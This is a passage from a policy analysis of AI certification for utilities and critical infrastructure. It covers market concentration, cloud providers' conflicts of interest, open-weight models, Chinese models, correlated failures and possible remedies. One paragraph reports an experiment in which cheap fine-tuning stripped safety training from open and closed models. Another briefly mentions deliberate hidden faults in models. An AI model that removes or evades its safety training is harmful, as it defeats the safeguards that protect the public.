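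Certification can also do harm by keeping useful products off the market. Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, estimates that in Germany the stricter rules might prevent between 225 and 1,875 deaths a year by making devices safer. Withdrawn products might cause between 163 and 1,884 extra deaths a year, and certification delays a further 700 to 4,200 deaths in total during the transition. The safety estimate assumes that the rules eliminate 75% of device-related deaths, so these numbers are not evidence of the regulation's actual effect on mortality. But the ranges for deaths prevented by safer devices and deaths caused by withdrawals overlap almost completely, which shows how much the case for certification can depend on which products it keeps out. For AI, the clearest parallel is a security tool that could have found a weakness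 in a utility's systems but was still awaiting certification.

### Cloud companies that check their rivals

A rule on computing power would have cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft check the certificates of AI models that compete with their own. Device certifiers avoid this conflict of interest because they do not sell devices. A cloud company could take longer to check a rival's model, demand extra documents or charge more for the protected hardware that attestation needs. It might also learn about a rival's next product before launch.

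Salop and Scheffman describe a similar tactic, in which a dominant firm buys a supplier that its competitors depend on and raises the price they pay. The firm sacrifices some profit on the supplies but gains more in the final market. A cloud company faces the same choice when it hosts a competitor. Let $h$ be its profit from hosting one customer of the rival's model, $m$ its profit when a customer uses its own model instead, and $d$ the share of the rival's customers who would switch to that model if the check took too long. If the rest move to another cloud, delay pays when

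$$d\,m > h$$

With $h$ at 10,000 euros and $m$ at 40,000 euros, delay is profitable if more than a quarter of the customers switch. Competition between clouds makes this less likely, since customers can use the rival's model on another cloud. Competition protects less if every large cloud company sells its own models and would gain from the same delays.

The dispute over Google's app store shows how hard such behaviour would be to detect. Google controlled which apps stayed in the store, and researchers could not separate the effect of the law from that of Google's own decisions. Researchers at the University of Oxford concluded that only data from Google could settle this, and called on app stores to publish more about how they police apps. If a cloud company refused many uncertified models, outsiders would also be unable to tell whether it was enforcing the law or protecting its own sales.

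### Who pays to certify an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from the utilities that use it, and so have no reason to pay for a certificate. A company that builds a product on the model could pay instead, but if the certificate covers the model's weights, competitors can use the same weights without sharing the cost.

Suppose certifying a model costs 100,000 euros and would be worth 20,000 euros to each of 20 suppliers. Together they would gain 400,000 euros, but no supplier would pay the full fee alone. The model would stay uncertified unless the suppliers formed a group or somebody else paid. Certifying complete systems avoids this free-riding because each supplier certifies its own product, but all 20 may then pay for much of the same testing.

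Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models may also make AI less safe. Countries and organisations that cannot train their own models depend on free ones. If they lose access and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to turn to informal channels or to foreign providers that Western regulators cannot reach. Restriction may also miss the main danger, because safety training can be removed from closed models too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did so by fine-tuning both an open model and a closed one. Fine-tuning the closed model took only ten examples and cost less than 20 cents.

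Gomes offers some evidence that users get round restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Some of these respondents had only suspicions, and the survey doesn't measure how much the bans reduced use.

Gomes's objection applies better to a general restriction on open models than to a rule for control rooms. A utility has a regulator, permanent premises and a licence that can be revoked, so it cannot easily move its grid software to an informal provider. Its staff, however, can paste a maintenance request into an unapproved chatbot if the certified adviser is poor or unavailable. The objection applies more strongly to a rule on computing power, because a developer who cannot rent a large cloud can run an open model on its own machines or abroad.

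Gomes favours regulating open models. The paper recommends letting developers distribute model weights widely, with hardware safeguards such as attestation to check how people run the models, and software safeguards such as safety evaluations before release. A certified-model rule could fit that approach if open models had an affordable way to earn a certificate.

### Losing cheap Chinese models

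Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that excluded them would reduce price competition as well as choice. According to the press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether American policy does enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

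Suppose an American model costs a utility 100,000 euros a year and a Chinese one, run on the utility's own servers, costs 40,000. The American supplier cuts its price to 70,000 euros to keep customers who might switch. If a rule then excludes the Chinese model, the American supplier can raise its price back to 100,000 euros. Utilities that were using the Chinese model would pay up to 60,000 euros more a year, and utilities that would never have bought it would pay up to 30,000 more.

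This second cost would be much smaller under a rule that covered only infrastructure. Utilities are a small part of the market for general-purpose models, and developers would still have to compete with Chinese models on price everywhere else. A rule that kept Chinese models off all large data centres would remove that competition. The cost would also depend on whether cheap open-weight models from other countries were good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

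If certification were based on test results, Chinese models that passed could still be used, which would preserve some competition. Governments that fear deliberate hidden faults will not accept this for the most sensitive uses, but such faults matter far less in a tool that drafts customer letters than in one that can open circuit breakers.

### A few certified models that fail together

If certification leaves only a few models on the market, one fault can affect many utilities at once. Suppose 100 utilities divide evenly among the certified models, each model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and a failure affects every utility that uses the model. If the models fail independently, the results are as follows.

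| Certified models | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Utilities affected by each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 25 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 5 |

In every row of the table, an average of one utility a year suffers a failure. With a single model, though, no utility fails in most years, and then all 100 fail together. That is much worse for a power grid, because utilities rely on their neighbours for help in an emergency. An attacker would also have a stronger reason to study a model that every utility used.

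Having more certified models helps only if they differ. Twenty products built on the same base model may share its faults. Even separately trained models may have similar blind spots if their developers all prepared for the same certification tests. Revoking a certificate can also cause a common failure, since dozens of control rooms may lose the same tool on the same day.

If the tests work, certification also makes each model safer. Cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the average number of affected utilities from one a year to one every ten years, however many models remained. A regulator would have to weigh that gain against the larger size of each failure, and might reasonably prefer somewhat more frequent failures if they stayed local.

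### Remedies for market concentration

Exempting small firms from certification works badly for critical infrastructure, even though it is the simplest way to protect them. A small supplier's model can open the same circuit breaker as a large supplier's. In the Austrian institute's survey, 90% of the device certifiers' clients whose size was known were small or medium-sized, so a similar exemption for devices would have excused most companies from the rule. A firm just below the limit would also have a reason not to grow. It would be better to base the threshold on the harm a system could cause and charge small firms lower fees.

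Shared or subsidised testing reduces each supplier's fixed costs without lowering the standard. A public laboratory could test a popular open-weight model once and publish the results, so that 20 suppliers that use it would not each have to pay for the same tests. Each supplier would then test only its own additions. A levy on utilities could fund this, since they benefit from having more suppliers. Large developers would lobby for the laboratory to test their models, so it should publish its selection criteria, such as the number of utilities that have asked for a model.

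Certifying each use separately would spare low-risk products the full cost. A tool that summarises manuals could pass a short test, and only a system that controls equipment would need the longest one. But a supplier with one model and five uses could have to pay five times. The withdrawn implants suggest that suppliers would first drop the uses with the fewest customers. A certifier could limit the repeated cost by assessing the shared parts once and charging a small extra fee for each additional use.

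Provisional certificates could let new suppliers start selling sooner, but certifiers may be reluctant to issue them. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* covered certificates for high-risk devices between 2012 and 2021 and found that certifiers seldom attached conditions. Only 13 of the 40 certifiers replied, so the finding is tentative. An AI rule would probably have to state when a certifier must offer a provisional certificate.

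Mutual recognition lets suppliers spread the cost of one assessment over several countries. Medical devices have a partial version, in which a single audit programme covers several countries' requirements. According to the Austrian institute, certifiers have issued 1,620 certificates under the new device regulation, roughly 9% of the total, after combining that programme's audit with the regulation's own. This suggests joint audits are workable, although each authority still makes its own decision. Exporters would gain the most from mutual recognition, while a small firm that sells only to local water companies would gain almost nothing and might face more foreign competitors.

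Cloud companies that check certificates and also sell AI models have a conflict of interest, so the two roles should be separated. A government could forbid companies from doing both, but that would break up existing businesses, and few other companies have enough computing power to take over. A less disruptive solution is to have an independent verifier examine the attestation and approve or reject it. The cloud company would have to act on the decision within a fixed time and publish how long it took to admit its own models and its rivals'. It could still overcharge competitors for protected hardware, so a competition authority would need to watch prices.

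None of these measures guarantees that utilities will choose different models, because every utility may prefer the market leader even when ten other models hold certificates. The regulator could track how many utilities depend on each base model and require the largest utilities to keep a tested alternative from a different developer. A conventional controller that a utility already keeps as a backup can be that alternative, because it is unlikely to share a language model's faults.
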